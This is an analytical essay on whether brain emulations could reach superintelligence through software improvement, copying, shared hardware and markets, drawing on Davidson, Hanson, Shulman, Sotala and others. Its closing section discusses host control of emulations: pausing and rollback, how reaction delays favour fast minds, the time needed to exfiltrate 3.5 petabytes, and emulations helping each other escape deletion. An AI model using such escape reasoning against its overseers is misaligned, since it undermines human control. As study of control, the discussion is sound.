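The weight α sets the relative importance of computing, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, extra thinking can't raise the pace above a fixed ceiling unless computing also increases. With equal weights and equal amounts of both inputs at the start, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ) times the starting pace, which is twice the starting pace for ρ = −1 and 32 times for ρ = −0.2. There is no ceiling when ρ = 0.

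In the simple growth model, a ceiling on research speed would end the acceleration. Once research reaches the ceiling, R grows by the same amount each year, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as long as the last, or 1.41 times as long for r = 2.

Tom Davidson's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) responds to an argument by Epoch AI. Epoch AI took an estimate of about −0.4 for ρ from American manufacturing, where the inputs are labour and machinery. If the same value held for AI research, even unlimited brilliant AI researchers could speed up software progress only about sixfold. Other economic estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at roughly 2 to 100 times.

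Davidson thinks these estimates are a poor guide to AI research. They come from cases where the ratio of labour to machinery varied by about a factor of two, but an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. In a survey he cites, AI researchers guessed that raising everyone in a lab to the level of its best employee would make progress six times as fast. He also expects bottlenecks to ease over time as researchers reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful.

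That last argument is much stronger for fast minds than for slow ones. Davidson expects AI researchers to reorganise within days or weeks, but at 1/120 of human speed, a change that takes a human team a month would take ten years.

He also argues that researchers need experiments, and that more efficient software lets them run more experiments on the same chips. Sceptics reply that the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that these grow as AI improves. An emulation doesn't have this problem, so the argument suits her unusually well. If she halves the hardware she needs, a test of the new version also needs half as much. But a four-week test still has to cover four weeks of her life, however few chips it uses.

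Davidson concludes that ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so a shortage of computing would matter little at first but a great deal later. He gives a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which he defines as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year without new hardware.

Economists have since tried to measure the relationship in AI companies. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much more computing per employee the companies used as computing became cheaper relative to wages. A large increase suggests that computing and employees can replace each other.

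They report the result as σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, thinking can substitute for computing, and if it is below 1, a shortage of computing eventually limits progress. Their first model gave 2.58, which would mean that computing puts no ceiling on progress. Their second model measured computing by the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. It gave a value indistinguishable from zero, at which extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

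The data can't settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI split its computing between research and training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. They note that this could badly distort the second result in particular. Davidson gives a separate reason to doubt that result. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the previous decade with no apparent slowdown in algorithmic progress.

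### What AI development shows so far

AI companies provide the closest existing analogy to a mind that improves its own software. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more staff or more computing. They find that this requires a 1% improvement in algorithms to speed up further improvement by more than 1%. (In the simple model above, the corresponding figure is 2 − 1/r per cent, which exceeds 1 exactly when r does.)

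That total is the sum of two effects. Past progress makes new ideas harder or easier to find, and better algorithms make AI systems more capable, which helps researchers find the next improvement. The first effect alone falls well short of the threshold in industries from farming to semiconductors, so the total can reach it only if the second effect makes up the difference.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. They calculate that for AI progress to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. They conclude that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining but that the feedback seems to be getting stronger. They stress that both the model and the data are very uncertain.

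The 15% threshold doesn't apply to emulations, because becoming cheaper wouldn't raise their score on the index. Even so, the result is discouraging for a poor emulation. AI companies have many skilled employees, far more chips than the engineer's owner has, and software that becomes more capable as it improves. If their feedback loop falls short, a lone engineer who thinks for three days a year is unlikely to have a stronger one.

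The comparison also shows how much hardware the more dramatic forecasts assume. In Forethought's scenario, the AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast as a person. Doing the same with emulations in the reference case would take at least 40 million H100s for each researcher replaced, twice as many as the world had bought by the end of 2025.

### Whether she could pay for herself

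Instead of doing research, the engineer could take paid work and use the money to rent chips. Highly skilled work pays about $200 an hour, while renting the 44,000 H100s costs $88,000 an hour. At human speed, she would break even only if running her became 440 times cheaper. Otherwise, she would have to earn $176 million in a 2,000-hour working year to cover her costs.

The necessary reduction ranges from 630-fold if the machine runs at 0.7 times human speed to 170-fold if it runs at 2.6 times. Running slowly on fewer chips makes each hour of work more expensive. The 720 chips cost $1,440 an hour, and the emulation needs 120 hours on them for each hour of thought, so an hour of her work costs about $173,000. In a full year she would earn $14,600, and the chips would cost $12.6 million.

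If software alone had to close the 440-fold gap, she would need to run on 100 H100s. These have 8 terabytes of fast memory, or about one bit for every three synapses, so her program could no longer store each synapse separately. Even if she could lose 80% of her synapses and still be the same person, the gap would be 88-fold.

Cheaper hardware could close the rest of the gap. If memory per chip doubled every two years and the rent per chip stayed the same, an 88-fold reduction would take about 13 years, and the full 440-fold reduction about 18. But rents rose 30% in 2026, which would push the break-even point from 440-fold to about 570-fold.

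Software has improved by this much before. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a language model to GPT-2's level by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But many researchers contributed to that reduction, and their hardware was growing at the time. They were also free to replace any part of the model, whereas the emulation must still be the same engineer after any changes.

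Once the cost of running a copy of her falls below the break-even point, her earnings can pay for more copies. If a copy costs $100 an hour to run and earns $200, the surplus covers the rent on a second copy, and the two can support two more. The number of copies would keep doubling until she ran out of customers or chips, or until competition among her copies pushed her pay down. Above the break-even point, every extra copy adds to the loss, so she needs a backer who is willing to pay for her.

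Competition from AI systems makes the target harder to reach. A large language model runs on about 8 to 16 H100s, so the chips that hold one emulation could run 2,750 to 5,500 AI systems. At $2 per chip-hour, each system costs $16 to $32 an hour. Customers would have no reason to pay the emulation more than that for work an AI system does equally well. To compete for that work, she would have to become 2,750 to 5,500 times cheaper by running on 8 to 16 chips, which is at or below Carlsmith's estimate for the brain.

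These figures still overstate how well she could compete, because an AI system usually works faster than a person and can serve several customers at once. A 2,000-word memo costs less than ten cents at typical 2026 prices for a leading model. If the engineer took three hours to write it, running her would cost $264,000 in chips alone. She could earn a living only from work that customers specifically wanted from her, for instance because they trusted her judgement or needed something only she remembered.

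### The 2008 argument between Hanson and Shulman

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts from a November 2008 exchange about what happens once an emulation becomes cheaper than a human worker. "Foom" is slang for a mind improving itself extremely fast.

In "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson expects dozens of groups to attempt an emulation once a project with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. The first working emulation would probably be too expensive to be much direct use. Its makers would look for ways to simplify the program while checking that the emulation stayed sane. Hanson thinks they would easily cut its cost by several factors of ten, after which improvements would quickly become harder to find. Because information leaks and there are few ways to build an emulation, he doubts that the leading project could be much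 more than a year ahead. He expects the world economy to grow much faster, with many owners sharing the gains.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could cut an emulation's computing needs so much without understanding how it worked. He argued that anyone who understood it that well could also make it smarter. Hanson answered that the first emulations would probably contain far more detail than they needed. The reference case already removes some of that excess by using event-driven simulation.

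Shulman replied to Hanson the same day in "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff". He argued that once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, the project no longer needs to recruit experts. It can copy the emulated experts it already has, and only hardware limits the pace of research. A government could give the project its data centres, or the project could pay for computing by selling books, music and games online.

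His reasoning uses nearly the same model as the one above. Knowledge grows at a rate of h × e, where h is the amount of hardware and e is the number of emulated researchers each unit can run, and e in turn depends on knowledge. But he reaches a different conclusion, that with little hardware diminishing returns may cancel out each improvement, while with a lot of hardware the feedback becomes explosive. This is wrong if efficiency follows A = R^r, because hardware then changes only the timing. It is right once there is a floor and other people are doing research too, as the comparison of 720 and 44,000 chips showed.

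Hanson accused Shulman of a basic economic confusion. He argued that selling emulations at a profit makes a company rich, but other rich companies can invest in research too. A company that uses its own emulations for research also gives up the money it could have made by renting them out. Shulman answered that a company with the only affordable design would get far more research for each dollar than its rivals. The economist James Miller pointed out that a promising rival could borrow whatever it needed to catch up. Shulman thought this would work only if lenders could rely on courts to enforce their contracts.

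The reference case gives Shulman some support. An emulation that costs $200 an hour uses 100 H100s at today's rents, so 20 million H100s could run 200,000 copies. Together, the copies would do 1,000 person-years of thinking in less than two days. A rival one year behind would be at a serious disadvantage.

However, thinking would no longer be the slow part. A four-week test at human speed would still take four weeks, and the copies might have little efficiency left to gain. If better software had got them down to 100 chips and the minimum was 15, they could double their efficiency fewer than three more times. Growth beyond that would need more chips or a better kind of mind. If the gains had come mostly from cheaper hardware instead, the software would have much more room to improve, and Shulman's scenario would be more plausible.

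In his post, Miller imagined a group that, before break-even, rents an enormous computer for just a thousand hours to prove that it has built a working emulation. That would cost $88 million in the reference case. Many governments and some individuals could afford it for the prestige alone, so the first emulation might run for a few weeks and then be stored on disk until chips get cheaper.

### Hardware that is waiting for the software

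How much hardware the first emulation has may depend on which obstacle people overcome last. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines a popular argument that cheap computers as powerful as a brain would lead to human-level AI within about two decades. Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), explains why they thought hardware and software were only weakly linked. Computers had become a billion times more powerful since 1970 without a similar leap in machine intelligence. Insights are rare, experiments take time, and 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten.

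If hardware is the last obstacle, researchers will build the first human-level mind as soon as they have just enough computing power to run it. Few chips will be left for copies, and the speed at which factories can make more will limit growth at first. If software is the last obstacle, computers will have kept improving in the meantime, so the first mind could run in many copies, or very fast, almost immediately. Shulman and Sandberg conclude that this later takeoff would be sharper and harder to predict than an early one.

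Sandberg notes that this applies to emulations if neuroscience is what delays them, which looks likely given the shortage of experimental data. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year until 2030, it could hold about 53,000 emulations, up from 450 in 2025, and nobody expects a human emulation by then.

In the growth model, the extra chips shorten the timetable without raising r. They could still make a hopeless project feasible, because a doubling that takes 290 years with one copy takes two days with 53,000, assuming r = 2 and no delays for testing. But Shulman and Sandberg were describing the first human-level mind, which would have no rivals for the spare hardware. If an emulation came late, AI systems would probably already be using most of the chips, and her owner would have to outbid the owners of those systems.

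## What changes when emulations share hardware

An owner who can't outbid AI companies for 44,000 chips might still rent time on a machine of that size, or pool chips with other owners. Emulations could take turns on one machine, share part of their memory, spread one mind over several sites, or join their minds. Each of these makes better use of scarce hardware in some way, but most don't increase the total amount of thinking.

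### Taking turns on one machine

When emulations take turns, one runs while the others wait with their working states stored outside the chips' fast memory. At each swap, every H100 has to load 80 gigabytes. This takes 1.6 seconds if the next emulation's state is stored in the ordinary memory of the same servers and each chip has its own connection carrying 50 gigabytes a second. The old state can be copied out at the same time because the connection works in both directions.

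The swap is fast only because 44,000 connections work in parallel. If the waiting mind were in a storage centre behind a single link of the same speed, loading it would take:

3.5×10^15 bytes ÷ 5×10^10 bytes a second = 70,000 seconds, or about 19 hours

The table shows what happens when ten minds share the reference machine, with 1.6 seconds for each swap.

| Length of each turn | Machine time lost to swaps | Each mind's speed, compared with having the machine to itself | Pause between turns |
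|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 62% | 1/26 | 25 seconds |
| 16 seconds | 9% | 1/11 | 2.7 minutes |
| 160 seconds | 1% | 1/10 | 24 minutes |
| 1 hour | 0.04% | 1/10 | 9 hours |

Long turns waste less time, but they make conversation difficult. If the emulated engineer asks another tenant a question, he can't answer until his turn, and she can't hear the answer until her next one. With the single link, turns would have to last 80 days to keep the wasted time down to 1%, and each mind would be paused for about two years between turns.

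A server with eight H100s and 2 terabytes of ordinary memory has room for only three waiting minds. Any others would have to wait on disk, and swapping them takes about 16 seconds at the disk speeds assumed earlier.

Emulations that take turns on the same hardware do no more thinking in total than one emulation running continuously. For work that has to happen in sequence, ten engineers at a tenth of the speed are much slower than one at full speed. Sharing helps when the machine would otherwise sit idle. If an engineer spends three quarters of her time waiting for test results from a laboratory, four minds like her could keep the machine busy and get nearly four times as much done. Sharing also gives a group access to specialists it only needs occasionally.

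### The slowest speed worth running

An emulation takes up memory even when it is slowed or paused. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains how Hanson used this fact to estimate how slowly an emulation could sensibly run. Halving an emulation's speed halves the cost of its processing but leaves the cost of its memory unchanged. Running slower therefore saves a lot of money only while processing is the main cost, so the slowest emulations should run at about the speed where the two costs are equal.

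Hanson used AI Impacts' figures for the brain to estimate that speed at between 10^−14 and 10^−6 of human speed, with a middle estimate of 10^−10. A mind running at the middle speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

In the reference case, the engineer needs 44,000 H100s for memory at any speed but only 9,000 for processing at human speed, so memory is the main cost. Slowing her down while her state stays in fast memory therefore saves almost nothing. According to an outline of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, an emulation's cost is roughly proportional to its speed, probably down to at least a millionth of human speed. On H100s, that proportionality ends while she is still running faster than human speed.

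A cheaper way to run her slowly is to keep her on disk and wake her occasionally. Storing her costs $70,000 a month and running her costs $88,000 an hour, so the two costs are equal when she is awake 48 minutes a month, or about 1/900 of the time. Waking her less often would save little. At these prices, 10^−10 would be the right speed only if her whole saved state fit into about a third of a gigabyte.

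Hanson's estimate also assumes that processing and memory keep getting cheaper at similar rates. If processing improves faster, as it has in server chips, memory becomes a larger share of the cost and very slow minds become less cost-effective. Cheap storage can preserve many minds, but a mind that is awake for 48 minutes a month is not progressing toward superintelligence.

### Copies with memory in common

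Two copies of the engineer start out identical, so a program could store whatever they still have in common only once. If S is the shared part and P is the part each copy needs for itself, n copies need:

total memory = S + nP

For a single copy, the shared state (S) and private state (P) add up to 3.5 petabytes. If 90% of her state could be shared, S would be 3.15 petabytes and P would be 0.35 petabytes per copy. Ten copies would then need 6.65 petabytes instead of 35, and would fit on about 83,000 H100s instead of 440,000.

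Copies of an emulation cannot share most of their working state, because it changes constantly. Of the roughly 20 bytes per synapse, about four are an address and two are the synapse's lasting strength. The rest record values such as how much transmitter is left and how recently a spike arrived, which differ between copies within seconds once the copies have different thoughts.

| What ten copies share | S | P | Total memory | H100s to hold it |
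|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the state | 3.15 PB | 0.35 PB | 6.7 PB | 83,000 |
| Addresses and lasting strengths | 1.05 PB | 2.45 PB | 25.6 PB | 319,000 |
| Addresses only | 0.7 PB | 2.8 PB | 28.7 PB | 359,000 |
| Nothing | 0 | 3.5 PB | 35 PB | 438,000 |

A program could use somewhat less memory than the second row shows by not storing the temporary values of synapses that have been inactive for a while, since those values return to a resting level. But this would also reduce the memory needed for a single copy.

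Learning then reduces the memory saved by sharing, because synapses can change within minutes, as Zanichelli and colleagues note. The program could keep one master list of strengths and give each copy a list of exceptions. Each exception takes 8 bytes, of which 6 identify one synapse among 170 trillion and 2 store its strength. Once more than a quarter of a copy's synapses have changed, its list of exceptions takes more memory than a complete private set of strengths. If a day's experience changed a random 1% of a copy's synapses, reaching a quarter would take about four weeks. Eventually, as new connections form and old ones disappear, the copies' synapse addresses also differ.

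An owner can restore the saving by deleting the copies and starting new ones from the same template. This suits short tasks but not long research projects.

Sharing memory also doesn't ease the bandwidth limit. Even in the unrealistic 90% case, ten copies on 83,000 H100s have to move ten copies' worth of data, so each would run at only 0.2 to 0.5 times human speed. Together they would do about as much thinking as one copy running on the same chips at 2 to 5 times human speed. A language model can answer many customers with one reading of its parameters because every answer uses all of them, but the engineer's copies would rarely need the same synapse at the same moment. Sharing memory therefore allows more minds to run without increasing the total amount of thinking, and for most research one faster mind would be preferable.

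### One mind on scattered hardware

Sixty-one owners with 720 H100s each would together have enough fast memory for one emulation. If their machines were on different continents, though, a message between them might take 50 milliseconds. The chips can simulate only about 1 millisecond of brain time before they have to exchange spikes, so with a 50-millisecond wait each time, the emulation would run at least 50 times slower than a human, however fast the chips were.

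The owners would gain very little by pooling their chips without moving them. Separately, each owner could run a copy at 1/120 of human speed at best, for a total of about half a person's thinking. Pooling would let them run a single copy at 1/50 of human speed, which is 2.4 times as fast as each separate copy but far less thinking in total. If they moved all the chips into one building, the emulation could run at human speed or a little faster.

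Dividing the brain where its connections are slowest would help. The corpus callosum, the main bridge between the two halves of the brain, has 200 to 250 million fibres, according to *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012). If each fibre carries one spike a second and each spike takes 8 bytes, the total is about 2 gigabytes a second, which a good long-distance link could handle. If the fastest connection between the halves took 5 milliseconds, a 50-millisecond link would slow the engineer tenfold instead of fiftyfold.

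Each chip also has to wait for the slowest of the others. If one of 44,000 chips runs at a tenth of its normal speed, so does the whole emulation. Even brief delays hold up every chip. If each chip is late for one exchange in a million, at least one will be late in about 4% of exchanges. If each is late for one in 10,000, that rises to 99%. Data centres can control such delays fairly well, but a network of home computers can't.

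This affects an old worry that digital minds could spread over the internet. Sotala estimated that a mind that took over as many home computers as the largest criminal networks of the time had could run 12,000 copies of itself. He assumed future computers 100 times as powerful as those of 2012 and a mind that needed only 10^13 FLOP/s. The reference emulation needs 60,000 times as much, so all those computers together would supply a fifth of the processing power one copy needs, even before counting the delays. His estimate would matter again if someone compressed a mind until it fitted on one machine. Until then, scattered hardware is a serious obstacle to a faster mind, though it works well for separate copies that each have a full-sized site.

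### Joining minds

Emulations on the same machine could also share knowledge without putting it into words. Sotala and Valpola use "coalescence" for connecting two or more minds until each can consciously use what the others know. Biological brains would need implants with millions of connections to do this. For two emulations on one computer, connecting a neuron in one to a neuron in the other might be no different from connecting two neurons within the same emulation.

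The hardware for a link between emulations would be cheap. If the link had as many fibres as the corpus callosum and each fibre made 2,000 synapses, it would have 500 billion synapses. Storing them would take 10 terabytes, the memory of 125 H100s.

Surgeons have cut the corpus callosum in some patients, and Sotala and Valpola interpret the result as two conscious minds, each with its own knowledge and attention. They expect that connecting two brains would instead merge two minds into one. They base this on biased competition, a theory in which each area of the cortex settles on one of several possible interpretations of its input, influenced by signals from neighbouring areas. With enough connections, areas throughout both brains would tend to settle on the same object or thought. The brains would first have to learn to interpret each other's signals, which they expect to take at least days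 and more likely months or years. Running a pair of emulated brains for a year would cost about $1.5 billion at $2 per chip-hour.

A pair joined this way might have two people's knowledge but only one train of thought. In the paper's example, an economist joined to a physicist might still notice a connection that neither would have known to ask about. But the pair would occupy 88,000 H100s, and two separate minds would get more routine work done.

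Sotala and Valpola prefer a design in which several trains of thought keep separate patterns of activity but share one set of synaptic strengths, so that all of them would know whatever one of them learned. This would largely solve two problems with copies, which would otherwise lose their common memory over time and each have to read thousands of reports.

The changes are hard to combine. If one train of thought strengthens a synapse and another weakens it by the same amount, the net change is zero, and what was learned in both may be lost. Merging is most likely to work for copies that have only just separated, because a given synapse still does the same job in each. Synapses in two different people's brains, such as Albert's and Bob's, don't match up this way. According to the paper, nobody knows what kind of merging process would leave a mind sane, and nobody has tested the idea on an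 emulation of even a simple animal.

A mind might also have good reasons to refuse to join. Joining would expose its own secrets and those other people had told it. Two minds might agree on a goal in general terms and discover afterwards that they disagreed about the details. An enemy could also build a deliberately flawed mind and offer it as a partner.

Copying only a skill would avoid some of this. Sotala describes the extreme case, in which a population keeps nearly all its skills in a few shared modules, so that once one mind masters something, the others can use it too. But this requires separating skills from the rest of a mind, which may be as hard as separating out memories.

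Joining emulations into one mind is the least proven kind of sharing, but if it worked, it could do more to produce superintelligence than any other. Taking turns and sharing memory leave each mind as it was, whereas a joined mind that could draw on a hundred people's expertise at once might be qualitatively better.

### One experience or two

If the host runs two copies of the engineer from the same state with the same inputs, they think the same thoughts at every step. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) assumes that the right program on a computer would be conscious, and asks whether two such copies have two experiences or only one. He calls the two-experience view Duplication and the one-experience view Unification.

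Part of Bostrom's case for Duplication is ethical. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would create no additional pain. And if the universe is infinite, as he thinks likely, every possible brain state already exists somewhere, so nobody could cause any pain. Bostrom finds this unacceptable. In a 2008 mailing-list discussion, a contributor who signed as Bruno called this argument wishful thinking, arguing that ethics can survive if some experiences are more common than others. But if each experience exists only once, as Unification holds, it is hard to see how one could be more common than another.

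Bostrom then asks when one experience becomes two. He imagines a computer made of thick wires. Drawing an imaginary line along the length of every wire changes nothing, but inserting a thin sheet of insulation there creates two computers, because each half could now respond to a different input without affecting the other. Moving the halves apart afterwards makes no difference.

By this test, two copies that take turns on the same chips presumably have two separate experiences, since the host could change one copy's input without affecting the other. A machine that does every calculation twice and compares the results at each step runs only one mind. If the host detects that two copies are in the same state and calculates their next step only once, they would share one experience until their inputs differ.

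Bostrom thinks there could be a fraction of an experience, such as 0.85 of one, if the insulation lets signals through at random or the components work only some of the time. The experience would feel the same, but there would be less of it. This also weakens Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement, because the engineer's experience could fade in quantity without her being wrong about any colour she sees.

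Whichever view is right, two identical runs give identical answers, so the second adds nothing to the group's intelligence. The number of minds matters for how much suffering a machine might contain and for any rule that allocates hardware per mind.

### Fixed quotas

When a site can't hold all its emulations at once, the host has to decide how to allocate the chips. Equal shares are simple but can leave every emulation with too few chips to run. If ten emulations divide a site of 300,000 H100s equally, each gets 30,000, which can hold only about two thirds of its state. It would be better to run six at a time in rotation, so that each runs 60% of the time.

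With a quota of 44,000 chips, an emulation can't run much above human speed, which seems to rule out speed superintelligence. The quota doesn't limit its software, though, so an emulation that compressed itself could run many copies on the same chips.

Tenants could also combine their quotas. Ten copies with the same goals might agree to pause nine and run the tenth on all 440,000 chips, at about ten times human speed if the machine scales well. If each new copy received its own quota, an emulation could get as much hardware as it wanted by copying itself, so an effective quota has to cover a whole family of copies. If two minds merge, the host would also have to decide whether the pair gets one share or two, and what happens if it later splits. Quotas would slow a rise to superintelligence only while the host keeps adjusting them.

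### A market for hardware

In a market, the chips go to whoever pays most. Hanson's Extropy article considers the example of an uploaded contract lawyer who is offered a loan to make a copy of herself. She agrees if she thinks the copy could repay the loan and still have a life worth living. The copy finds work, and the same reasoning then applies to another copy. This continues until lawyers' pay has fallen to the lowest amount that any capable upload will accept. Only a few uploads have to be willing to be copied, and copies of just one might end up making up a large share of all contract lawyers.

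Hanson expects selection to favour minds that value life even when it is hard and that don't much mind a copy ending when it runs out of money, which he calls being "evicted" from its brain and body. He doesn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible, because over many rounds of copying, the families that grow most should be those that earn the best long-term return on their investments, including training and rest.

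A small advantage could determine who gets copied. Sotala and Valpola imagine a worker who is 0.1% better than the next best and willing to be copied without limit. Employers might all choose her, leaving the runner-up with no copies. If minds willing to merge work better, the same process would favour people who care little about keeping a separate identity.

None of this can start until an emulation earns more than it costs to run. Suppose the engineer's running cost has fallen to $100 an hour and copying has pushed her pay down to $101. Comparing an edited copy with an unedited one for four weeks would cost about $134,000. One copy saving $1 an hour would have to work continuously for about 15 years to pay for that test, but 10,000 copies pooling their savings could pay for it in about 13 hours.

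Competition would leave each emulation too poor to improve itself, but it might make a family of copies very rich. Sotala similarly notes that what such a group could do with its wealth depends on how well its members cooperate. Hanson thinks some families would decide centrally how many copies to make, so that they could charge enough to recover the cost of training. A family that did this could afford research.

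Markets favour collective superintelligence more than the other forms. They reward extra speed only where customers will pay for it, and Hanson notes that the first uploads would work mostly with people and machines operating at ordinary human speed. He also warns that uploads might go mad or lose the ability to learn after a few hundred or thousand years of experience, which would limit how much experience one very fast mind could accumulate. But a family of near-identical workers could be at a disadvantage in creative work, where a superintelligence would most need to excel.

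Governments could change the outcome by banning or taxing copying. Hanson expects strong pressure for a ban and argues for a tax instead, with the proceeds going to people who lose out. He admits that a tax would slow growth in total wealth, though he thinks wealth would still grow faster than without uploads. He also opposes delaying the transition to uploads. Like Shulman and Sandberg, he expects a later transition to be more sudden, and he thinks it would give the first uploads a larger lead.

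### Control by the host

Whoever runs the machine can pause an emulation, slow her down, refuse her more memory or restore an earlier version of her. No employer has this much power over a biological employee. Pausing her is also quick and reversible, since saving her complete state to the machine's own disks takes about eight seconds. An operator who wanted to prevent emulations from becoming superintelligent would have better tools than anyone trying to restrain a group of people.

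These tools depend on somebody noticing in time. If the host's staff spend an hour deciding what to do, a tenant running at 2.6 times human speed has less than three hours to think, and one running at 50 times human speed has about two days. The host may also be unable to interpret a tenant's brain activity. It may not want to intervene either, because a host that earns money from its most capable tenant has a reason to give her more chips.

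An emulation who wanted to leave her host's hardware would have to transfer 3.5 petabytes of data. Over a single outside link running at 50 gigabytes a second, that would take 19 hours, the same as loading a mind from distant storage, and she would need another 44,000 chips at the destination. A host could therefore make it very hard for her to leave unnoticed by keeping the outside link slow, at least until someone finds a way to compress her data. A slow link would also protect her from thieves, who Hanson fears might steal one copy and force millions of duplicates to work as slaves.

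Strict control could, however, provoke resistance. Hanson argues that groups integrated into a society rarely revolt, while slaves and sharply separated classes sometimes do, so he thinks treating emulations as property would be especially unwise. Emulations that expected the host to delete them would have a strong reason to help one another escape its control. A host might get more lasting cooperation from emulations that could own their savings, sign contracts and move to another machine.
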